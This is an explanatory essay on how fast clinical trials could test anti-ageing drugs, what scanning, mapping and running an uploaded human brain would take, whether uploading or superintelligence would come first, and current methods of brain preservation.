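Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and researchers need a huge study to tell such a small benefit from chance. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months because the vaccines plainly worked. If AI produced equally effective drugs, he thinks each might take about a year from start to finish. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said only that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Patel then supposed that they would take a year.

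Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, mistakenly attributes the one-year figure in that conversation to Amodei, but her objection applies just as well to his essay. Teslo, who trained in genomics, argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and better AI could reduce that number. But knowing that a drug will probably work does not shorten the time its effects take to appear in patients.

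Teslo's example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after the menopause. Rats lose bone in much the same way when researchers remove their ovaries, and drugs that help the rats usually help women. As a result, 83.7% of phase III trials (the large trials that companies run before seeking approval) succeed in osteoporosis, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet these osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, because researchers have to wait until enough participants break a bone. Teslo counts only two drugs left in late-stage development.

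A trial of a drug against ageing would have to wait for deaths instead. Suppose a company recruits 10,000 people aged 70 and gives half of them a placebo. Among untreated people of that age in a rich country, roughly 2% die within a year, and the rate rises by about 9% with each further year of age. If the drug multiplies the death rate by r, a standard formula gives the number of deaths that the trial needs:

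deaths needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln r)²

With that many deaths, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. A drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth has r = 0.8, so the trial needs about 630 deaths. Fewer than 200 participants would die in the first year, and it would take a little over three years to reach 630. With only 1,000 participants it would take about twenty. The same method, adjusted for drugs whose effect grows over time, gives these estimates for a trial of 10,000 people:

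| What the treatment does from age 70 | Time needed to detect it |
|---|---|
| Halves the death rate at once | 5 months |
| Cuts the death rate by a fifth at once | just over 3 years |
| Stops ageing completely | just over 4 years |
| Halves the speed of ageing | about 6½ years |
| Cuts the death rate by a tenth at once | about 10½ years |

Amodei is right about a therapy that quickly makes people younger. If it gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds, the company would know within months. But a trial of a drug that stopped ageing altogether would need more than four years, because the treated participants would start out no healthier than the others and the gap in death rates would then widen by only about 9% a year. Even with 100,000 participants, the trial would take about two years.

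These estimates leave out the time needed to recruit participants and run smaller safety trials first. They also leave out late side effects, such as the cancers that ER-100 might cause.

### Measuring something other than death

Researchers can shorten a trial with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Suppose regulators accepted a blood test of biological age as an endpoint. After two years, a drug that halved the speed of ageing would leave treated people biologically one year younger, on average, than people on a placebo. If the change in individual readings had a standard deviation of five years, about 800 participants would be enough to detect the difference. A trial that counted deaths would need 10,000 people and six and a half years. The blood test requires far fewer people because every participant's reading provides information,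 whereas in a trial that counts deaths, the great majority survive and provide little.

No such test exists yet, and the history of bone density suggests that one would be slow to arrive. Doctors have measured bone density since the 1980s. In 2013 an academic group called SABRE set out to show that it could replace fractures as the outcome measured in osteoporosis trials. Dennis Black, one of the group's leaders, told his university, UCSF, that they eventually collected data from 52 randomised trials with 160,000 patients. The US drug regulator, the FDA (2025), accepted the measure twelve years after the project began. The think tank IFP blames much of the delay on the work of tracking down different companies' data on a budget of about $2 million. AI could plausibly have done much of that work faster, but it could not have made the companies hand over their data.

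The regulator now accepts the change in hip bone density after 24 months in place of fracture studies, which can take two to five years. This shortens trials modestly but reduces the number of patients needed much more, since IFP expects trials to need only 500 to 1,000.

SABRE could check its measure against dozens of trials of drugs that had prevented fractures, but researchers can't check a test of biological age this way because nobody has yet shown that any drug slows ageing in humans. For the first anti-ageing drugs, researchers will have to count deaths or serious illnesses, or else regulators will have to trust a test that might be wrong.

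Fluoride treatment made patients' bones denser, but a trial found that it did not reduce fractures, because the new bone was more brittle. Amodei wants biomarkers of ageing that a drug cannot improve without improving health. Even an accurate biomarker can miss a danger elsewhere in the body. Merck tested odanacatib on more than 16,000 women and found that it worked against osteoporosis, but abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke. A trial of 800 people might easily have missed the stroke risk.

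Teslo sees more promise in speeding up small early trials, which test how a drug behaves in people. These trials would also supply some of the human data that AI systems lack. In Australia, most of them need approval only from an ethics committee, not from the regulator, and people in the industry told Teslo that patients start treatment about twice as fast as in the United States. A superintelligence could recommend this rule to other countries, but their governments would have to adopt it.

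### From a proven therapy to everyone who needs it

Amodei is more cautious about how quickly treatments will reach people than about how quickly AI will discover them. He pointed out to Patel that it took a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and that polio survives in remote places although a vaccine has existed for more than 50 years. He expects AI to discover drugs so quickly that the approval system won't keep up. He worries most about poor countries, where a cure may exist for years before many people can get it.

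A delay of a few years can determine who benefits from a therapy. Dario Amodei's father died of hepatitis C shortly before the arrival of drugs that cure about 95% of patients, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*. Suppose that within a year of its arrival, a superintelligence invented a therapy that stops ageing, and that safety trials then took two years, the large trial four, and manufacture and delivery two more. Nine years in total would be very fast, since clinical trials alone now take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. At present death rates, about a quarter of 70-year-olds and nearly two-thirds of 85-year-olds would die before the therapy reached them.

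Some old people would not want to wait for a large trial to prove that a therapy works. An 85-year-old with a 7% chance of dying within the year has much less to lose from an untested therapy than a healthy 40-year-old, who has time to let others try it first. If regulators allowed it, the oldest people might start treatment several years before the trial ended. Some would probably die of side effects that the trial would have revealed.

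## What would it take to upload a human brain?

Uploading would replace the ageing brain instead of treating it, which would avoid the years of waiting to see whether a drug slows ageing. But every method that can show individual synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another, destroys the brain. Each person could therefore be scanned only once, and any detail the scan missed would be lost.

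*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of neuroscientists' progress. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal steps. A program that copied a grandmaster's moves from records of her games, without working them out as she does, would simulate her play. Uploading requires an emulation of one particular person. Philip Shiu, one of the report's five authors, owns shares in the brain-emulation company Eon Systems, but the report openly describes what has not worked.

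### Fixing and imaging the brain

Researchers start by pumping chemicals through the blood vessels of an animal's brain to preserve its structure as the animal dies. To upload a human brain, they would then have to scan about 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue containing 86 billion neurons and roughly 170 trillion synapses, though estimates of the number of synapses range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

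The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. A scan therefore has to divide the brain into voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, 10 to 20 nanometres across. At 20 nanometres, the scan would contain as many voxels as there are pixels in a photograph of the Earth's entire surface with pixels 2 millimetres wide. At 10 nanometres, the raw images would take up about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15% of the world's digital storage capacity in 2025. Compression can shrink such images 128-fold while keeping them usable for later work, so a few very large data centres could store them.

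Electron microscopes easily resolve synapses. Technicians stain the tissue with heavy metals, cut it into slices about 30 nanometres thick and photograph every slice. The fastest machines scan with 91 beams and average up to 200 million voxels a second, including downtime. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of them would take about four years to image a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large, so it would take roughly 190,000 microscope-years, on machines that cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each. The images show the shapes of cells very well but little of their chemistry. Two synapses that look the same can contain different receptors, the proteins that determine how the receiving neuron responds.

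Expansion microscopy enlarges tissue by embedding it in a gel that swells in water and pulls the tissue's molecules apart evenly. A light microscope can then resolve details that would otherwise blur. One such method, LICONN, expands mouse brain tissue about 16-fold in each direction and resolves details about 20 nanometres wide and 50 deep. At that scale, a whole human brain would become about five cubic metres of gel. Fluorescent antibodies can label chosen proteins in the same tissue, so researchers can see which synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it.

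LICONN is slow, taking 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, but it used a standard, fairly cheap microscope. Another expansion system, ExA-SPIM, records 56 times as many voxels a second. The table shows how long each approach would take to image one human brain.

| Method | Voxels per second | Microscope-years |
|---|---|---|
| 91-beam electron microscope | up to 200 million | 190,000 |
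| Expansion microscopy as LICONN does it now | 17 million | 900,000 |
| LICONN's resolution at ExA-SPIM's speed | 946 million | 16,000 |

Nobody has built the machine in the bottom row. ExA-SPIM reaches its speed at a resolution far too coarse for tracing neurons, and the estimate of 16,000 assumes that better optics will increase the resolution without reducing the speed. If they do not, the figure could be up to 56 times as high. Imaging time also depends heavily on the number of staining rounds. A microscope can distinguish only a few colours at a time, so labelling twenty proteins might take four or five passes, each as long as the first.

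With a single pass, 16,000 microscopes could image a brain in a year. At ExA-SPIM's price of $175,000 to $250,000 each, they would cost about $3 billion to $4 billion. Over four years, 4,000 microscopes would be enough. If each cubic millimetre of brain took an hour and a half to handle, the project would also need about a thousand technicians for a year. Laboratories now usually expand sections much thinner than a millimetre, which would mean many more pieces to handle.

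Scanning a human brain is much easier at lower resolution. A group of X-ray facilities called SYNAPSE can already image a cubic millimetre a minute, fast enough to scan a whole one in a little over two years. It aims for a resolution of 300 nanometres, which shows cells and long fibres but not synapses.

### Tracing the wiring

Software then has to turn the images into a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and their connections, by following each neuron from one image to the next. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images at 20-nanometre spacing, so even a very low error rate per image can result in a neuron being cut in two or fused with its neighbour.

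People still correct many of these mistakes by hand. In the largest piece of human brain imaged at this resolution, which is about a cubic millimetre, proofreaders spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, a whole brain would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google Research, makes proofreading up to 84 times as fast on high-quality images, but a whole brain would still take 3.6 billion hours, or nearly two million people working full time for a year. The real total might be much lower, because most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with few connections. Even so, software would have to do nearly all of the checking.

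Barcoding could make the software's task easier. Viruses carry genes for a random mixture of marker proteins into living neurons, giving each neuron its own label, so the software can match pieces of the same neuron across a gap or a damaged slice. This is more practical in laboratory mice than in people, because someone who wanted an upload would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, and one of the better viruses reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells.

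Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, estimates in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping one would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and take up to 17 years, with nearly all of the money going to human proofreaders. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain yet, so Schons's estimate is untested.

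A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. If costs rose in proportion, Schons's figure would become about $120 billion and Wellcome's $9 trillion to $26 trillion. This probably overstates the cost, since a human project could reuse methods developed for the mouse project. Even at $120 billion, the microscopes would be a small part of the total, and the price of a human connectome would depend far more on how much checking people still had to do.

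### From a map to a working model

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a computer also needs equations for what each neuron does. One of the simplest treats a neuron as a leaky container of electric charge:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V₀ is its resting value, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. More detailed models add equations for the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, or divide each neuron into several compartments. Nobody knows how much of this detail a faithful emulation needs.

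The equations need values that the wiring does not supply, such as the strength of each synapse. Some can be inferred from structure, since larger synapses in the mouse cortex are reliably stronger. Others depend on molecules. In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers stimulated neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also release molecules that act on cells they have no synapse with.

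In animals, researchers can record a brain's activity and adjust a model of the brain until it matches the recording. This is hardly possible in people. The best probes have recorded about 100 human neurons at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during brain surgery. A human emulation would therefore need rules, learned from animals, for predicting a neuron's behavior from its shape and molecules.

The model then needs a body, real or virtual, or at least an environment that sends it sensations and responds to its actions, because brains deprived of sensation or movement stop working normally. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a disagreement over how closely the new body must resemble the old one. A pianist's skill is tuned to the length and weight of her own fingers, and hormones from the rest of her body affect her moods. But people lose limbs, and receive artificial ears and transplanted organs,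 without losing their memories or becoming someone else. This suggests that a roughly suitable body would be enough if the upload can learn to use it.

### Worm, fish, fly, mouse and human

No animal has yet been through the whole process. The table shows the state of the field in 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Recorded at once | Mapped | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
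| Worm | 300 | about half | about ten connectomes | 136 neurons in a virtual body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | over 70,000, about once a second | whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | single circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | most of the brain, but not cell by cell | complete | whole brain, for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | up to 1 million, twice a second | 1 mm³ of cortex | 230,000 neurons of visual cortex |
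| Human | 86 billion | about 100 | about 1 mm³ of cortex | 86 billion simplified neurons with estimated wiring |

A wiring map alone is not enough to emulate even a worm. Biologists published the worm's map, or connectome, in 1986, and nobody has yet emulated the whole animal. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm (2024), links 136 model neurons to a virtual body with 96 muscles, and the body wriggles towards a chemical in a realistic zigzag. However, its builders adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses until its activity resembled recordings from real worms, rather than measuring the strengths in the worm itself. The resemblance is therefore partly a result of that adjustment.

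The best evidence that wiring matters comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues used the leaky-container equation to model over 127,000 fly neurons and their 50 million synapses. When they simulated a sugar signal, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They made 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, including what would happen if they silenced or activated particular neurons in living flies, and 91% proved correct. They tuned only one number, the overall strength of all synapses, which left them little room to force the model to fit. But the model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it leaves out gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neurons, as well as most of the chemicals that alter a fly's mood and alertness.

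Fly models with virtual bodies look more lifelike but are weaker evidence that a brain can be emulated. In 2025 Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fly that walks, makes rapid turns in flight and steers through winding trenches. An artificial neural network controls the fly. The network learned by imitating recordings of real flies and uses none of a fly's wiring. NeuroMechFly, another virtual body, comes a little closer to emulation, because in a 2024 version a model based on the real wiring of the fly's visual system helped it follow another fly.

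Fish models have similar limits. A simulated zebrafish larva called simZFish, and a robot built on the same design, can hold their position in flowing water by sight alone. The model reproduces one reflex, and its controller represents groups of neurons as single units.

A model can also match one measurement and fail another. In 2020 the Allen Institute published a model of 230,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, tuned to fire as real neurons do when the animal sees moving stripes. Three years later, researchers found that it got the pattern of electric currents across the layers of the cortex wrong, and they had to change its connections. Many different settings can produce the same firing, so a match does not show that a model works the way the brain does. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the model and the animal in the same way, or put both in situations not used for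 tuning. An upload could recognise the original person's sister and tell her familiar stories, but still make different decisions from that person in a new situation.

The largest model of a human brain is further from an emulation than its size suggests. Researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips. According to Asimov Press, the team estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of its members and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The model simulated about five minutes of brain activity and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain, depending on how often its neurons fired. It showed that computers could handle that many neurons, but it contained almost none of the synaptic detail that distinguishes one person from another.

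In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish larva and the fruit fly in three to eight years, and of a human in a few decades. Schons thinks his readers may live to see a human brain running on a computer. These forecasts are not independent, because the Allen Institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the 2025 report with Schons. The forty years of work on the worm are a reason to be cautious about the three-to-eight-year forecast, although researchers now have far better tools than they had for most of that time.

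A 2026 review proposes a different measure of progress, the "measurement-defined emulation scale", which rates the fidelity a model can achieve by how detailed, complete and easy to update its underlying measurements are. Ruohan Zhang, who developed the scale with colleagues, argues in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* that the number of neurons in a model matters less than how much of a living individual's brain researchers can observe. Zhang and colleagues have in mind a digital twin, a model that researchers keep correcting against the living brain it copies. An upload made by destructive scanning could score very well on detail and completeness, but researchers couldn't correct it afterwards because the original brain would no longer exist.

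### The rules by which a brain changes

The update rules are the rules by which neurons and synapses change over time. Learning and memory depend on them, and even hearing a telephone number changes the brain slightly. A synapse that has just been active may weaken or strengthen for a few seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks.

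Without update rules, an emulation's wiring would never change. It might answer a question about its childhood, since the old connections would still be there, but it could not remember being asked. It would probably behave plausibly for seconds or minutes and then fail to keep up with a conversation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, an online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), lists nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, different cell types and realistic timing as the requirements for a minimal emulation, but does not mention learning. A model could therefore meet this standard without being able to form new memories, which would make it useless to someone who hoped to go on living.

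Neuroscientists know some of the rules by which synapses change. In one of the best known, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires a few hundredths of a second before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. But the simple form of this rule fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts, and researchers worked out most such rules by stimulating cells in artificial conditions. They cannot easily check the rules under natural conditions, because the microscopes that show synapses in full detail destroy the tissue. A scan records how strong each synapse was at death but not how it reached that strength.

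Small molecular differences can also have large effects on the mind. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, act on one family of receptors and impair the formation of new memories. Common antidepressants change how people respond to emotional events, and the hormone oxytocin influences the bond between mothers and newborns. An upload with slightly wrong update rules might therefore resemble the original person on a drug that never wore off. It would start with the same memories, but it would learn and react differently and gradually become strange to its friends.

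Errors could also build up. If a faulty rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 1% each day, the synapse would be about 38 times too strong after a year. Living brains have mechanisms that limit such growth, and an emulation could copy them, but these mechanisms are also update rules and could be wrong too. Signalling from moment to moment seems much more robust, since some people can still think and speak after losing a large part of the brain to injury or surgery.

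To learn the rules directly, researchers could grow human neurons of many types, stimulate them in different ways, fix them after a set time and measure what had changed. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, which is little compared with the scan, but 100 million measurements could cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the microscopes. Nobody knows how many would be needed. A million might be enough if each type of neuron follows its own fairly simple rule, but even 100 million might be too few if the rules change with hormones, sleep and neighbouring cells.

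Most differences between people's brains probably lie in the wiring, so researchers would have to scan each person, but they could learn most of the update rules once and reuse them for everyone who uploaded later, perhaps adjusting them for a person's genes. The worm would be a sensible first test, because it can learn to seek out a smell that it associates with food. If an emulated worm learned this as real worms do, without its builders tuning it to do so, that would be better evidence for uploading than another simulation of 86 billion neurons.

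### What an upload would cost to run

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that running a human-scale brain model would take 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion calculations a second. Storing 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses would take 2.7 petabytes. Keeping track of learning would roughly double this, and storing some of the numbers less precisely would reduce the total to about 3.5 petabytes.

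Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding 3.5 petabytes would take about 40,000 of them. Many synapses are very weak, and if an emulation could leave out the weakest half without harm, about 20,000 chips would be enough. Leaving out the weakest three-quarters would reduce the number to about 10,000. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year.

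Memory sets the number of chips only if the software is efficient. A simple program would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take about 200,000 chips for the arithmetic and millions to move the data in and out of memory. Most neurons fire only a few times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it avoids nearly all of that work. Researchers have used this method on much smaller networks, but nobody has shown that it works across 20,000 chips, which would have to send one another an enormous number of signals. The Fudan model ran far slower than a real brain on 14,000 older chips, even though it had less than a third as many synapses.

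The level of detail an emulation needs could change these figures more than anything else. In their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10¹⁵ and 10³⁰ calculations a second, depending on how much of the biology matters. About fifteen H100s can do 10¹⁵. If an emulation had to track individual molecules, no currently planned computer could run it. The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 chips assumes that modeling each neuron as a handful of compartments, with fairly simple synapses, is enough.

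Hardware prices are easier to predict and will probably fall. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory, so fewer than 6,000 could replace 20,000 H100s, although each costs more to rent. If the cost of computing halved ten times, the hourly price would fall from $40,000 to about $40.

Speed is harder to achieve. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all the chips have to exchange signals before the next step. With 20,000 H100s, the arithmetic for the neurons alone takes about 11 millionths of a second per step, so the emulation could run at perhaps five times human speed, but not ten. An upload running a thousand times as fast as a brain, as Bostrom imagined in 2003, would have to finish each step in a ten-millionth of a second. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, so signals could not cross a large data centre, and the whole emulation would have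 to fit into a much smaller machine.

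## Which would come first, uploading or superintelligence?

Besides extending life, uploads could speed up research if they ran much faster than brains, and many transhumanists once expected superintelligence to arrive that way. If uploads did come first, that would show that uploading doesn't require superintelligence. If superintelligence comes first, it may develop uploading soon afterwards, and nobody will find out whether human scientists could have done it alone. Brain research could also lead to a powerful AI with some of the brain's abilities before anyone makes a working upload.

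### Uploads as a route to superintelligence

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that brain emulation has a well-defined goal and that engineers can estimate how far away it is, which nobody could then do for AI. Emulation also seemed not to require an understanding of intelligence, because a good enough copy of a clever person's brain would be clever even if nobody knew why.

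If the first upload were a talented engineer, her employers could copy her for just the cost of the hardware. As chips improved, all the copies would run faster. They could also test changes to their own software on spare copies, keep the ones that made them cleverer, and repeat. The economist Robin Hanson imagined such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016), in which copies of a small number of very productive people do nearly all the work. He thought this period might last only a year or two by the calendar, because such fast minds would soon invent whatever came next.

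Hardware estimates now make uploading look like a poor route to superintelligence. By one forecast, the world will have the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. If each upload needs 20,000 chips, all of them together could run 2,000 uploads. One per cent of the chips could run 20 uploads, which at five times human speed would do the work of about 100 people. The same one per cent could run at least 25,000 copies of a leading AI model. Engineers might make uploads run on far fewer chips by training a neural network to imitate one. The network could probably imitate the next few seconds of someone's behaviour. But to check that it would change over ten years as the person would, engineers would need a full upload that had lived through ten years.

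AI has also advanced much faster than neuroscience since 2008. For uploads to come first, governments would probably have to stop AI development for decades and let brain research continue.

### The case against emulation research

Some people who fear that superintelligence would kill everyone think that the research leading up to emulation makes this more likely. They would still welcome a finished upload, since a faithful one would have human values and could perhaps help to keep dangerous AI under control.

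Before researchers can emulate a whole person, they will have partial results, such as an accurate model of one type of neuron, a working patch of cortex, or the rule by which some synapses learn. AI companies have far more money and engineers than neuroscientists do, and they could use any of these results to make their systems more capable. None of the results would give those systems human values. On this view, emulation research does good only if it succeeds completely, and solving anything between 5% and 95% of the problems, which is where most projects stop, does harm.

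Gaps in the data make this worse. If researchers cannot measure the update rules, they may train a neural network to stand in for those rules. The resulting system might behave like the original person for half a minute, then gradually become something else because it would not learn the way a human does. Its builders would have failed to upload the person, but they would have a capable AI that began as part of a human being.

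One reply is that AI developers have borrowed very little from the brain so far. Biology inspired the original idea of a neural network and, more loosely, the networks that first learned to recognise images, but most later advances came from mathematics and engineering. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress, and a $100 million emulation project would be 7% of a year's relevant neuroscience, the project would bring AGI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days, or less than a day. Critics answer that neuroscience has contributed little because so little of the brain was understood, and that a project close to a working upload would produce much more that AI developers could use. The calculation does rely on the period when brain research had least to offer. But AI companies are improving their own methods quickly, and by the time anyone understands the brain's learning rules, those rules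 may no longer be better than what the companies already use.

Researchers might avoid the danger by mapping the brain's wiring without studying how neurons learn, and even some critics think wiring maps may be harmless, but the resulting upload would be unable to learn. The objection therefore has most force against research on how neurons learn, which is also the research that uploading most needs. Secrecy would not help much, since a project this large would employ thousands of people for many years, and some of them would leave for AI companies.

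### What superintelligence would still have to wait for

Most people who have compared the two technologies expect AGI first. The Allen Institute forecast that human emulation was a few decades away, while many AI researchers expect AGI within ten or twenty years, and some much sooner. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work specifically on brain emulation, with total funding of probably a few tens of millions of dollars a year, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions. AGI is also the easier task, because its designers can use any method that works, whereas an upload has to reproduce the peculiarities of one person's neurons.

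A superintelligence could then take over the parts of the work that consist mainly of thinking. The table shows what would be left.

| Step | What superintelligence could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the update rules | choosing experiments, improving simulations | neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature |
| Practising on mice | finding and correcting errors in the model | at least two months for each round of scanning and testing |
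| Building microscopes | design and planning | making 16,000 of them, when factories make a few hundred similar ones a year |
| Scanning a human brain | directing robots | several weeks of chemical treatment, plus the imaging itself |
| Tracing the wiring | nearly all of it | very little |

Factories could build microscopes while other work went on, but most of the remaining steps have to happen in order. Researchers can't usefully test a mouse emulation until they have some update rules to put into it, and scanning a person before the mouse emulations work would be reckless, since there would be no second chance. Adding up the delays gives about six months from AGI to the first upload if everything works the first time and someone spends roughly $10 billion on equipment. It would more likely take over a year, especially if researchers also practise on monkeys.

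Simulation might shorten the wait for the update rules. In principle, a computer could follow every molecule in a synapse and work out how the synapse changes, without anyone having to grow cells. At present this is extremely slow. Simulating ten seconds of part of one synapse's chemistry took about 2,400 processor-core hours, and a useful virtual experiment might cost between $20,000 and $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. A superintelligence could not make a neuron mature in an afternoon, but it might find much faster ways to run the simulation.

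Even a year may be too short for anyone to trust the result. If faulty update rules slowly changed an upload's personality, its friends might not notice for months. An upload running at five times human speed would live through a year in about ten weeks, but a careful person might want to see ten years of its life before agreeing to a scan.

Preparing now would save little of this time. By a rough estimate, spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring the first upload forward by just over a week, because a superintelligence would redo most of the intellectual work anyway.

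The first upload would also not make uploading available to everyone. Each brain needs about 16,000 microscope-years of imaging. If a microscope lasts five years and costs what similar ones cost today, each person would use up $560 million to $800 million worth of microscopes. Scanning a million people a year would require 16 billion microscopes. Superintelligence might well reduce these figures a great deal, but someone who was 80 at the time of the first upload could easily die before their turn.

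### Could anything scan a living brain?

A better scanning method would change this estimate more than anything else, but there are physical reasons to doubt that one exists. A scan has to show details about 15 nanometres across throughout the brain. Magnetic resonance imaging can show features about a tenth of a millimetre wide in a living brain, which is several thousand times too coarse, and at finer scales the signal from each point becomes too weak to detect. Light microscopes can show features a thousandth of a millimetre wide, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because brain tissue scatters light. Sceptics add that no known channel could carry the necessary petabytes of information out of the skull without damaging the brain.

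Many transhumanists hope that nanorobots will scan the brain. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that billions of them will do this from inside, travelling through its capillaries. Such machines would greatly weaken the objection about petabytes. If they worked out the wiring inside the brain and sent only the results, 3 petabytes over a year would come to about 95 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection can handle. Synapses change over days and weeks, so a scan might have to finish in a day to be consistent, but that would still take only about 35 gigabytes a second.

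Seeing the synapses is harder. A robot in a capillary may be a few hundredths of a millimetre from the synapse it has to examine, more than a thousand times the width of the details it has to resolve. It would have to see through the tissue in between or push through it without breaking anything, and nobody has designed a machine that could do either. The physical argument is therefore good evidence that improved versions of present scanners would fail, but weaker evidence that a superintelligence would, because it might find a method nobody has thought of. Even then, it would need time to build the robots and test them in living animals.

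### Preserving brains until the technology exists

People who die before these technologies arrive might still benefit if their brains are preserved until then. *Refactoring cryonics as structural brain preservation* describes how future doctors might revive them, either by repairing the brain with molecular machines or by scanning it and running an emulation. Neither method exists, so the brain might have to stay preserved for decades or centuries.

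Extreme cold can preserve a brain until uploading becomes possible. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule that every 10 °C of cooling halves the speed of chemical reactions. Liquid nitrogen is 233 °C colder than the body, so by this rule it slows reactions about ten million times, and a day's worth of decay would take about 28,000 years. But it is difficult to get the brain that cold without wrecking it, because ice crystals crush and tear cells as they form.

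Cryonics organisations therefore use vitrification. They pump cryoprotectants, chemicals that work like antifreeze, through the blood vessels, then cool the brain until it becomes a glassy solid without forming ice. But cryoprotectants enter the brain slowly and draw water out of it, so it shrinks. In rabbit experiments described in an abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, a cryoprotectant called M22 prevented visible ice damage but shrank the brain enough to distort and hide its fine structure.

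Aldehyde fixation instead uses chemicals such as formaldehyde to tie proteins together, which holds the tissue in place within minutes. Neuroscientists have long used aldehydes to prepare brains for the microscope, but a fixed brain cannot be revived just by warming it. The person would have to be uploaded, or machines would have to undo the fixation molecule by molecule. Choosing between the two methods therefore partly means choosing between biological revival and uploading.

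In 2015 Aurelia Song, who later founded the preservation company Nectome, combined chemical fixation with cryopreservation. Her method fixes the brain with aldehydes, adds cryoprotectants slowly enough to avoid shrinkage, and then vitrifies it. In *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, she describes how the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth watched her preserve a rabbit and a pig over three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers and imaged them himself. He and another neuroscientist, Sebastian Seung, traced neurons through the images and awarded her the foundation's prizes. The 2024 review *Structural brain preservation* calls this the only technique shown to preserve a mammal's connectome in a form that should last a century.

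Song started the procedure on the pig and the rabbit before their hearts stopped. As far as specialists know, doctors may not do this to people anywhere in the world, even if the patient is dying and asks for it, so Song spent nine years adapting the method to start after death. Experiments on rats showed that it had to begin within about twelve minutes of death, with a blood thinner given beforehand to prevent clots. In a pig, her team completed the surgery in four and a half minutes, and the neurons appeared traceable. She also preserved a rat five minutes after its heart stopped and kept half of its brain in an oven at 60 °C overnight. That half looked almost as good as the half she had kept cold.

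Nobody has yet reported preserving a human brain to this standard. Song's best attempt was on a 46-year-old man who had died of motor neurone disease and donated his body to research. She began 90 minutes after his death, which is fast for cryonics, but some regions of his brain received no chemicals, and Hayworth did not think the neurons could be traced even in a region the chemicals had reached. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a case in which doctors removed a woman's brain about 20 hours after she died and soaked it in fixative for two weeks. Synapses were still visible under the electron microscope, but the tissue was full of small holes.

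*Honey, I shrunk the brain* offers some better news about vitrification. It discusses a man who was short of oxygen for two days before he died and whose brain received the cryoprotectant M22 three hours after his death. Samples of his cortex, stored in liquid nitrogen for four years, were badly shrunken but showed no obvious ice damage. When researchers diluted some of the cryoprotectant, neurons returned to their normal shapes. This suggests that some of the distortion is reversible, although samples from one man's cortex cannot show what happened in the rest of his brain.

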